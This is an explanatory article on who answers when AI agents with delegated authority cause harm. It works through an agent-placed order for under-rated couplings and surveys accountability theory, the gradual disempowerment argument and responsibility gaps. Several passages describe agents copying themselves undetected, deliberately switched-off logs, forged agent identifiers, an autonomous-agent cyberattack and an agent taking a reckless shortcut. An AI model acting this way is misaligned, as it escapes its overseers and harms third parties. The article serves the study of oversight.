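# Human accountability for AI agents with delegated authority

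## What delegation and accountability mean when software acts for people

Human accountability for AI agents concerns who must answer when software acting on authority from a person or organisation does something harmful or unwanted. The subject draws on political science, the law of agency, computer security and AI safety research. It became a practical matter in the mid-2020s, when companies began to let AI systems place orders, make payments, file documents and delegate some of their work to other AI systems.

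An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or moving money. With the right action tool, an agent can buy a share that a chatbot could only recommend. Stein points out that how much an agent does unprompted depends on how someone has configured it. Voice assistants check with the user at most steps, but the owner of a coding agent can set it to carry out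 a long run of actions from a single instruction. So someone usually chose how much supervision an agent would get, even if nobody chose the particular action it took.

Agents are spreading fast, though from a narrow base. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated from download counts that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a downloaded tool may never be run, and software development accounted for 90% of them. Large companies have moved first. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations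 stayed at 22%. These percentages count respondents describing their own employers, so they may not match the share of firms. In the UK, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Of these, 32% used AI of any kind, up from 16% the year before, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Agents are only one kind of AI, so at most about a third of British businesses can have been using them that spring.

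### Delegation and redelegation

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Delegation means giving another party authority to act within stated limits. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) borrows the idea from the study of organisations. Principals delegate because they lack time, expertise or information, and in doing so they lose some direct control over what others do in their name. On this account, delegation redistributes responsibility without removing any of it. Mateescu adds a condition that would be hard for many products to meet. The principal must grant the authority deliberately and be able to narrow or withdraw it later, so switching on a service and accepting its general terms is not enough.

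The limits on delegated authority can concern money, time or the type of task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, gives the example of a user called Alice, who owns a trading agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The authority lapses automatically at the second time, but Alice still owns the agent. If the agent placed a trade a minute too late, it would therefore lack authority but still have an owner. Authority matters to the other party, who wants to know whether the trade binds Alice, and ownership matters to anyone who lost money by it and wants to know whom to pursue.

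Redelegation is passing part of one's authority on to someone else. A human employee who brings in a contractor usually leaves traces without trying to, such as a purchase order, an email or a colleague's memory of the conversation. Two AI agents can make the same arrangement in a second, at any hour, and the only record may be what their developers thought to store. The agent that receives the authority can also pass it on again, creating a chain of several agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from the AI company Google DeepMind, is designed for networks in which both people and AI systems hand out tasks and receive them.

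### An order for machine parts

Suppose a purchasing manager at a company that builds conveyor belts lets an AI purchasing agent reorder standard parts when stock runs low, up to $5,000 an order, provided the parts meet the company's specification. One night, shaft couplings run low. The purchasing agent hires a price-comparison agent run by another company and sends it a part number and a budget. The comparison agent finds nobody selling that part within the budget, so it asks a supplier's sales agent for an equivalent. The sales agent offers a coupling with the same dimensions and describes it as equivalent. The purchasing agent accepts. A payment agent confirms that the payee is genuine and the amount is under the limit, then pays.

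The couplings arrive and they fit. A few weeks later one of them shatters under load and injures a machine operator.

Every step looked permitted. The manager had approved reordering, which covers asking for quotations. The comparison agent's job was to find offers, the sales agent's was to sell what the supplier had in stock, and the payment agent ran its assigned checks. The problem was the word "equivalent", which meant the same load rating to the conveyor company but the same size in the supplier's catalogue. The load rating was in the specification, but the purchasing agent sent the comparison agent only a part number and a budget. Nobody authorised the purchase of a weaker part, and no agent lied, concealed anything or tried to evade supervision.

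### What accountability requires

Intuitively, the injured operator deserves to see somebody held accountable, but people often use the word "accountable" as little more than praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality that officials or organisations display, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call them to account. For agents, the mechanism is what matters, because an organisation might have plenty of the virtue and still offer the operator nobody to question.

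Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum, meaning a person or body with standing to judge, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. It has these parts:

1. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. Volunteering information when it suits does not count, and neither does publicity.
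2. The forum can put questions and pass judgement on the answers.
3. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them, even if no one ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" with ombudsmen in mind, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

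Under this definition, the forum need not be the actor's principal. Courts, for example, judge people who never worked for them. In the couplings case, the machine operator delegated nothing to anybody, yet has about the strongest claim to an explanation of anyone involved, so it is not enough for each agent to report back to whoever engaged it. An accountability chain, the set of links that connect an action to a person or organisation that must answer for it, has to be open to people outside the line of delegation.

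Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that the actor have something at stake. An agent can explain its conduct on request, possibly better than the manager could. But fines, dismissal and disgrace work on people and organisations, and it is hard to see what an agent stands to lose unless the law gives it assets of its own. Tomašev and colleagues include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in their account of delegation, which they apply to AI systems as well as people. Authority transfers to software easily enough, but accountability in Bovens's sense does not, at least not yet. A principal can shift it to another person or company, by contract for example, but handing a task to an agent leaves accountability with the principal or with no one.

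Accountability also starts only once there is conduct to explain. This is true of Bovens's sequence of explanation, debate and consequences, which the more recent *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps. Bovens allows that accountability has a preventive side as well. In ordinary life this is most of its value, because people who expect questions take more care. With an AI agent, the manager feels that effect when she sets the limits, perhaps months before the order, and nobody feels it when the agent makes the purchase.

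### Five things that come apart

Participants at a Washington workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warned of a growing "traceability crisis". According to the institute's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), current login and record-keeping practices assume an identifiable human behind each online action, whereas agents work across tools, platforms and organisations in ways that can hide who is behind them. "Traceability crisis" is a useful phrase, but it covers losses of attribution, traceability, accountability, moral responsibility and control. These are easy to treat as one thing, although any of them can exist without the others.

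Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and which principal stood behind it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) discuss a cyberattack by autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and note that the attack was eventually attributed to OpenAI. Knowing whose agents they were does not by itself establish what instruction set them going, what access they had, or at which step they went beyond it. Answering those questions requires traceability, which means that the authority and steps behind an action can be reconstructed from reliable records. The payment for the couplings would be attributable but not traceable if it carried the conveyor company's digital signature but every message leading up to it was gone.

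An agent's actions can be traceable without anyone being accountable for them. Suppose a city publishes the complete log of an agent that allocates parking permits. A resident who lost her permit can read each step, but no official has a duty to reply to her. Bovens makes the general point that open government gives forums the information they need but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the conduct.

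Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame or praise, which usually depends on what that person knew, or ought to have known, and could have done. A minister who answers Parliament's questions about the blunder of an official she had never met, and then resigns over it, has been thoroughly accountable, though few people would think her guilty of much.

Control is the ability to change or stop what an agent or a group of agents does, as distinct from knowing what it did. A programmer who releases an agent onto rented servers with no way to shut it down deserves blame for the damage it later does, but cannot prevent that damage. Someone can also have control without attribution, as when a website owner blocks all automated traffic and stops an agent without finding out whose it was.

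These distinctions matter because a remedy for one shortage can look like a remedy for all of them. Hadfield and colleagues propose identifiers that tie an agent's actions to registered records, so that investigators can link harm to a responsible legal person. This addresses missing attribution by establishing what some writers call thin identity, a link from an agent's action to a human or corporate principal. Thick identity, by contrast, distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting unit with its own goals. The injured operator would have learned from these identifiers which companies' agents took part in the order, but would still have lacked the load rating. Whether any of those companies then had to explain itself would depend on a court or regulator taking up the case.

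### Who might have to answer for the couplings

Participants at the Washington workshop observed that governance frameworks often concentrate on the companies that develop or deploy AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology reports their view that responsibility must extend across builders, integrators, platforms and end-users. In the order for couplings that produces a long list:

- the purchasing manager, who set a spending limit and did not ask to approve substitutes;
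- her employer, the principal, which put the agent to work and fitted the parts without testing them;
- the software company that built the purchasing agent, and let it send out a part number without the load rating;
- the developer of the language model inside that agent;
- the company behind the comparison agent, which went looking for an "equivalent" with only a part number to go on;
- the supplier, whose sales agent offered the weaker coupling, and perhaps the factory that made it;
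- the operator of the payment agent, whose checks covered the payee and the amount and nothing about the goods.

Several parties are also entitled to ask for an explanation, and each would start with a different person on the list. The operator may sue, a workplace safety inspector may investigate, an insurer may refuse to pay until it has seen the records, and the conveyor company's directors may want to know what their purchasing department has been running at night.

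Courts and insurers routinely deal with cases like one injury from one order. The larger concern is what happens when a great many firms buy, pay and hire this way. Some researchers connect this concern with gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. Sceptics doubt that a perfect record of the order would have given anyone more power over it. Does human oversight weaken because nobody can follow chains of delegation like this one, and would being able to follow them restore it?

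## The argument that oversight erodes through ordinary delegation

Economies and governments serve people fairly well most of the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which introduced the hypothesis of that name, gives two reasons for this and argues that AI weakens both. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human labour and judgement to function. For example, a state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to run good schools, whoever wins the election. Implicit influence is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it. The closest exception is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to attend to its citizens.

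Some of the oversight inside institutions is implicit in this sense. Officials apply rules with discretion, police officers and soldiers can question or refuse an order, and even a totalitarian state has to find people willing to staff its security services. An AI system under its owners' control would not defy an order out of personal conviction, and Kulveit and colleagues give this as one reason states will want such systems. Review after the event also gets harder, because a parliamentary committee can question a human official but might find an AI system's reasoning too complex to follow, or need another AI system to follow it.

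Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that delegate more decisions to AI, and possibly become unable to compete at all. Regulation widens the gap because employers must cover minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people but face few comparable costs for AI systems. A firm that expects to automate a job soon also has little reason to train anyone for it, which presumably leaves fewer people able to check the AI's work. Firms, ministries and consumers can bring this about without planning to, by following ordinary incentives, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

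### The accountability version

That argument is about dependence: the trouble starts when institutions stop needing people. A narrower argument is about accountability, and it is easier to check because it applies to agents that companies already use. It has four premises:

1. Competition rewards organisations that delegate to AI agents with less supervision.
2. Agents redelegate, so there are more and more steps that no person decides.
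3. Some links go unrecorded and duties overlap, so no one has to answer for the result.
4. Institutions correct themselves largely through people who have to answer for what they do.

The conclusion is that human oversight weakens although no agent evades it.

Suppose the manager at the conveyor company stopped approving orders one by one because rival firms restock overnight. If nobody kept the message in which another company's agent asked for an "equivalent" coupling, the conveyor company learns only that a supplier's part broke. It switches suppliers but doesn't change the purchasing agent. A few months later, the agent buys another part that is the right size but the wrong strength.

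Different people defend different parts of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue for premise 1 and, in discussing officials and soldiers, for part of premise 4. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) support premise 2 in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They point out that an agent can call copies of itself or program a new agent, which may be quick and cheap, and that nobody has a method for telling when this has happened. Premise 3 comes mostly from people who work on identity and liability. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for identifying agents, says that once an agent's delegate delegates again, no system in commercial use can establish who authorised the final action. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* adds that after a mistaken purchase every party can arguably blame another. The fullest defence of premise 4 is in two 2026 papers on how delegating to software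 differs from delegating to staff.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had already brought several of these points together. It describes a "collective disempowerment" in which separate groups, each with its own incentives, gradually hand central functions to AI systems. The same passage cites research on how eroding accountability lets organisations push the harms of their algorithms onto others. The paper also insists that ceding power in this way is not inevitable, because it would result from human decisions.

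The four premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Even if people stop correcting institutions, something else might correct them, such as automated monitoring that catches the under-rated part before anyone installs it. The argument works only if nothing replaces the people, or if people cannot oversee the replacement.

### What disempowerment researchers propose

Kulveit and colleagues do not propose agent identity as a remedy. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they sort the partial measures they can think of into four groups:

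- Measurement, for example of the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation, which stands in for how well people can understand it.
- Limits on AI influence, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. The paper expects these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting round it.
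- Stronger human influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- System-wide alignment, a research programme on how whole societies of people and AI systems could keep serving human values.

The item on the list closest to accountability is a call for cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or "insufficiently accountable". Giving accountability so little attention is more defensible than it may seem, because if the danger is that institutions stop needing people, flawless records would not remove it. A society could know exactly which agent did what, and for which company, even if its economy no longer needed most of its citizens.

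Raymond Douglas, joint first author of the paper, published a list of follow-up research projects four months later, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Raymond D, 2025). It covers historical parallels, simulated societies of agents, ways to make AI complement people instead of replacing them, and indicators of disempowerment. Douglas says the project on indicators is the one he most wishes he could do himself. The list does not include identifying agents or tracing their authority. Douglas does write that red tape against disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term", and that it depends on finding barriers that are both useful and feasible. A requirement to record who delegated what to whom might be such a barrier, though Douglas does not say so.

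The disempowerment researcher David Krueger, another of the 2025 paper's six authors, has also written about agent identity. He co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It gives "overreliance and disempowerment" as one reason for such measures, and says that societies need to know, at minimum, how far they rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified. Krueger then co-wrote *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which raises the concern that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Jan Kulveit was one of many contributors to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which suggests agent IDs as a way to improve monitoring and trust between agents. The report warns that its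 authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

These endorsements are modest. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls for further study before anyone adopts its measures, and *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experimentation in which agents without IDs can still use services. So at least one disempowerment researcher thinks identity would help, but none of these works treats it as a primary safeguard.

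Identity is not on the 2025 programme's list, but it may matter more than that suggests because some of the proposed measurements would need it. Adding up unsupervised spending by AI systems, for example, requires some way to tell which payments an agent made and whether a person approved them. The total would still be hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, questions whether figures on AI adoption clearly track disempowerment and suggests adding evidence such as interviews with the people using the systems. The post describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. That person would have enormous power on paper without knowing how to use it. A manager who has a complete log of ten thousand agent messages but doesn't know which one mattered is in a similar position.

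### Haste and concealment

Suppose the injured machine operator's lawyer asks for the conversation in which the supplier's sales agent described the weaker coupling as equivalent. The comparison agent kept no messages and the supplier has no log, so there is no copy to hand over.

The gap the lawyer sees could have more than one cause. Perhaps the supplier's engineers rushed to launch the sales agent before a trade fair. They set it to save only completed sales and meant to revisit the setting later, but did not. That would be structural erosion, a loss of oversight that comes from incentives and organisation, with no agent trying to escape it. Or perhaps the sales director knew that the coupling was weaker, expected complaints, and told the engineers to switch off the logging of negotiations. That would be adversarial evasion, in which an agent or a person deliberately avoids oversight.

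These cases need different remedies. The hurried engineers would probably have kept the conversation if their software had saved it by default, or if a large customer's contract had required them to keep records. The sales director would have met that requirement with a false log, so stopping him would take records that a second party holds or signatures that reveal any alteration. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list three attacks that an identifier has to withstand, none of which the engineers would have tried: altering the ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a trusted issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent.

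When oversight erodes through ordinary delegation, deliberate evasion also becomes harder to detect. As long as most companies lose most of their agents' conversations, a missing log proves nothing, and a director who is hiding something can blame haste as others do. Once logging is routine, a gap is a reason to investigate. People who mainly fear deliberate evasion, whether by humans or AI systems, therefore still have good reason to care about sloppy record-keeping.

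### Whether competition rewards less supervision

Customers might pay for supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with anything important unless someone can see what the agents are doing. Chan and colleagues expect several kinds of organisation to want agent IDs, and cite the history of HTTPS, which secures the connection between a browser and a website. HTTPS became normal without a central authority enforcing it, after browser makers, search engines and others pressed for it. Insurers could also press for supervision. An insurer that had paid for the operator's injury would have good reason to charge the conveyor company more unless a person approved substitute parts. If enough customers and insurers wanted close supervision, it would be a selling point and premise 1 would be false.

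Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for the premise but do not compare firms that supervise closely with firms that do not, so it remains a forecast. There is some reason to think, though, that the market will not preserve oversight on its own. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build profitable infrastructure, such as protocols that let agents communicate, and to undersupply tools for monitoring and incident reporting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with other companies' agents, places gradual disempowerment outside its scope but briefly explains why market forces do little to check it. Each handover from a person to an agent can look reasonable and stay well controlled. The resulting harms, such as a loss of dignity at work or of control over one's own life, are not economic, so they hardly show up when a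 company assesses its risks.

HTTPS is also an easier case. It costs a website little, slows nobody down, and protects the customer who is deciding whether to type in a card number. Having a person approve substitute couplings delays the conveyor company by a night, and it would have protected a machine operator who was not a party to the sale. Buyers can be expected to demand protection for themselves, but they have less reason to demand it for third parties or for the public's ability to keep track of what companies are doing.

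The best form of the objection may be that competition affects records and supervision differently. Logging costs little and runs at machine speed, while human approval is slow. Competition could easily lead companies to supervise their agents less and document them better. Premise 1 would then be true, but premise 3 would be harder to defend because the links would be on record.

Premise 1 also leaves out the harm people can do to themselves with technology when no rival is pressing them. Douglas complains that some readers took the 2025 paper to be mainly about competition, and so might think that dealing with competition would solve the whole problem. A manager may stop reading her agent's requests for approval because there are forty a day and she has never needed to refuse one. If boredom is enough to cause this, supervision would decline even if insurers were demanding, unless they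 checked that managers were reading the requests.

### Whether a person decided anyway

In a sense a person decided every step of the couplings order, since the manager set the limits and the agents stayed within them. People already decide many things in advance, as with standing orders at a bank, and nobody complains that humans have lost control. A critic of premise 2 could say that agents merely extend this practice.

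However, an instruction to an agent differs from a standing order because it usually does not settle in advance what will happen. Chan and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on agentic systems, call this underspecification: the user supplies a goal and the system works out how to reach it. The manager never decided what "equivalent" meant. Each further agent in a chain may have to settle another question of this kind, and the further down the chain the question arises, the less likely it is that the person at the top could have foreseen it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a user to audit agents several steps removed from the one she instructed. They suggest, among other things, that an agent should stop at certain points and ask the human principal for fresh authority. That would put a person back into the chain but slow the work, and whether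 companies would accept the delay depends again on premise 1.

The available evidence does not establish how common long chains are. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents. The survey is good evidence that many organisations cannot see everything their agents tell each other, but it does not measure how often agents redelegate or how serious the consequences are when they do. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant expected people to lose track or control of millions of interacting agents. Another comment in the study treats interactions between agents more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in their own right. Premise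 2 describes something that agents can do and have reason to do, but its claim that this happens "more and more" is so far a projection.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios in general, with Kulveit and colleagues as one of his two main targets. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows matters down. The people in them lose influence without interpreting what is happening, organising or fighting back. Societies threatened by technology have usually not been this passive. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better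 placed to organise than weavers were.

He also objects to the assumption of a uniform, worldwide rollout. Early choices can fix a technology's path for a long time, as when Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently that he expects several trajectories. For agents, the length of delegation chains, and whether anyone records them, could therefore depend on a few early decisions about technical standards and could vary by country. Premises 1 and 2 seem to assume instead that the outcome follows from what the technology makes profitable.

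The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues write more about how pressures reinforce each other than about how people might resist them, and when they discuss protest, they mostly explain why a state with AI could predict and suppress it. But they also say that intervention is currently possible and devote a section to it, so they do not treat the outcome as fixed. They consider differences between countries too, and worry that a country which holds back on AI to protect its citizens' influence will lose economic weight to countries that do not. Jedlička himself acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

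This kind of erosion might also provoke less resistance than power looms did. A weaver could see the loom and knew who owned it, but people are unlikely to protest over an unlogged message between a comparison agent and a sales agent. Jedlička partly answers this by arguing that people are moved by whom they regard as responsible for a harm, whether or not they are right. Workers who blame AI for lay-offs may mobilise even if bad management was the true cause. That makes resistance more likely than the four premises allow, but not necessarily well aimed, and a campaign against the wrong company would leave the faulty arrangement in place. The critique therefore weakens the claim that erosion will go unopposed more than the claim that missing records make it harder to correct.

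### Whether obedient agents would report more than staff do

Premise 4 depends on a contrast between people and software, which *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, describes in detail. When a human delegate approves something, that person is responsible by default, but when an agent approves something, no one is responsible unless someone has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility. Review bodies also developed to match the pace at which people delegate, and agents produce work fast enough to overwhelm them. Finally, current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, so a reviewer doesn't see the hesitations that would reveal an unsure colleague.

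*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds a case in which accountability lacks its preventive effect. An agent is assigned to rescue a failed series of physics simulations on a supercomputer. A scientist doing the same job would think of her own future before taking a reckless shortcut. If the agent takes one, people will change permissions or question its operators, but these responses only indirectly affect the process that chose the action.

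However, human staff often report poorly. They forget, cover up mistakes, and leave awkward things out of emails. *Governing AI Agents* notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which arguably makes them more transparent than human agents. *Accountable partial understanding* concedes that groupthink, insider threats and the diffusion of responsibility are old problems among people. Software can also be easier to correct. Once the conveyor company knows about the load rating, a single change to its purchasing agent fixes every future order. If it taught twenty human buyers instead, some would eventually forget or leave.

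This is a serious objection, and it shows that premise 4 is too strong as it stands. Institutions can correct some mistakes without making anyone answer for them, but news of the failure has to reach someone who can fix the cause and has a reason to. Detailed logs help the news get there if someone knows what to look for. In the couplings case, every agent could have truthfully reported that the purchase was within budget and matched the required dimensions, and nothing would have prompted a question about the load rating. *Governing AI Agents* also cautions that visibility into agents remains limited because they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

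The strongest reply in defense of the premise is that an obedient agent reports to its principal, so it helps managers hold their operations to account but does much less to help anyone hold the managers to account. Suppose the conveyor company's directors had learned that the couplings were weak and decided to keep using them until the stock ran out. A human buyer told to keep quiet might refuse, resign, or call the safety inspector. An agent that did only what its owners wanted would record the instruction accurately, but the log would belong to the directors.

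## How responsibility spreads until no one answers

Nobody at the conveyor company knew the couplings were weak when its agent placed the original order, so blame is harder to assign than it is for directors who knowingly leave weak couplings in their machines. The argument about erosion depends on no one having to answer for results like that. Long before companies used AI agents, scholars had described how this can happen under three names: the problem of many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone. These are different ideas that lead to different conclusions about who is to blame for the couplings, though writers on AI sometimes combine them, as a column on AIhub does with many hands and the crumple zone.

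### Many hands

Thompson (2004) argues in *The Problem of Many Hands*, an essay first published in 1980, that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Neither blaming whoever is at the top nor blaming everyone solves this. Thompson still thinks individuals are responsible more often than either approach suggests. He holds people responsible if they helped to cause the outcome and did so without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

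Thompson (2017) rejects many of the usual excuses in *Designing Responsibility*. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because if it excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and no one would be responsible. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. An executive who pleads ignorance is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she did not foresee the particular one.

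On this view, several people are partly to blame for the couplings. The purchasing agent's developers could not have predicted this order, but anyone who builds software for buying machine parts should know that a part can fit and still be too weak. The comparison company cannot excuse itself by saying that its competitors would also have asked for an "equivalent". The manager could have asked to approve substitutes. Each lapse looks small next to the operator's injury, and Thompson accepts that this is common. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, one can give every individual a fair share of the blame without accounting for all the harm.

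Thompson's remedy is to make specific people responsible for an organisation's design. They would look for structural faults and fix them or recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. At the conveyor company, an engineer could be responsible for checking what the purchasing agent leaves out when it hands work to other agents, without having to predict which omission would injure someone.

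Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, recounts the four levels at which she found the problem. No single person in a software company is responsible for every development decision, separate groups write separate parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the fault may turn out to be in the hardware. Machine learning has added more people, since developers often start from a pre-trained model that many people built.

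Agents make this worse in a way Nissenbaum did not have to consider. In principle, someone could have listed the contributors to a 1996 program before switching it on, but no one could have listed the contributors to the couplings order in advance, because the agents chose their counterparties that night. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing harm through pre-trained components. If the same is true of chains of agents, better records would solve much of the problem of many hands.

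### The responsibility gap

Records are less useful if there is no culprit to find, and Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines there is none. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

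Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift correctly but could not predict what it would do after it had adjusted its own program. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the error is not a defect either. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

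Matthias would presumably say that nobody is responsible for the couplings. The purchasing agent may not have learned anything since it was installed, but Matthias also worries about machines that work too fast for anyone to supervise, or that have information their operators lack. Both could be true of agents that settle an order overnight.

Matthias and Thompson disagree about how much a person has to foresee. Thompson asks only whether mistakes of that kind were likely. Matthias argues in a footnote that such knowledge does not help to decide who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. That standard seems too demanding. Few people would excuse a haulage firm for skipping brake checks just because it could not say which lorry would crash. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling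 a machine without proper warnings. This leaves a smaller gap, made up of harms that happen even though everyone took reasonable care.

The couplings case may not fall within even this smaller gap, because the conveyor company could have closed it by waiting until morning, when its purchasing manager would be back at her desk. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose.

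### The moral crumple zone

In practice, somebody often does get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot gave control to the crew. Two of them had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than steer. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became believable again and the stall warning resumed.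 The French investigators described a combination of causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, and she says that some failures produce no crumple zone. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had been at work for months by the time the public heard of it. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed straight after a highly publicised accident, when they seem to have been able to prevent it.

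The purchasing manager is an obvious person to blame. She set the spending limit, and her employer can discipline her without any software company having to admit a fault. How unfair that would be depends on what she could have done. If the software let her require approval for substitutes, she had some control and deserves some blame. If her employer only told her to review a log too long for anyone to read, the review made her look responsible without giving her any control.

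Thompson would find several people at fault and Matthias would find none, while Elish suggests that people will blame one person, possibly the wrong one. That makes "no one answers" a doubtful description. The conveyor company might dismiss the manager, consider the matter settled, and leave the agent's settings unchanged. The manager would have answered for the failure, but the next order could go wrong in the same way.

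The AIhub column adds that people in the crumple zone quietly correct an AI system's mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the manager had caught three weak parts earlier in the year, the directors might have seen an accident-free record and decided that the agent needed less supervision.

### When a vague instruction is convenient

In these accounts the person who delegates is at worst careless, but some people may delegate to benefit from conduct they would not engage in themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes 13 studies in which Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested this with more than 8,000 participants. *Nature* published the studies in 2025.

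The researchers used a die-roll task, in which participants see the result of a roll, report it, and earn more money for higher numbers. Some participants reported the number themselves. Others gave a machine instructions for reporting it, in one of three ways:

| Who reported the roll | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported the number | 95% |
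| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-point scale running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

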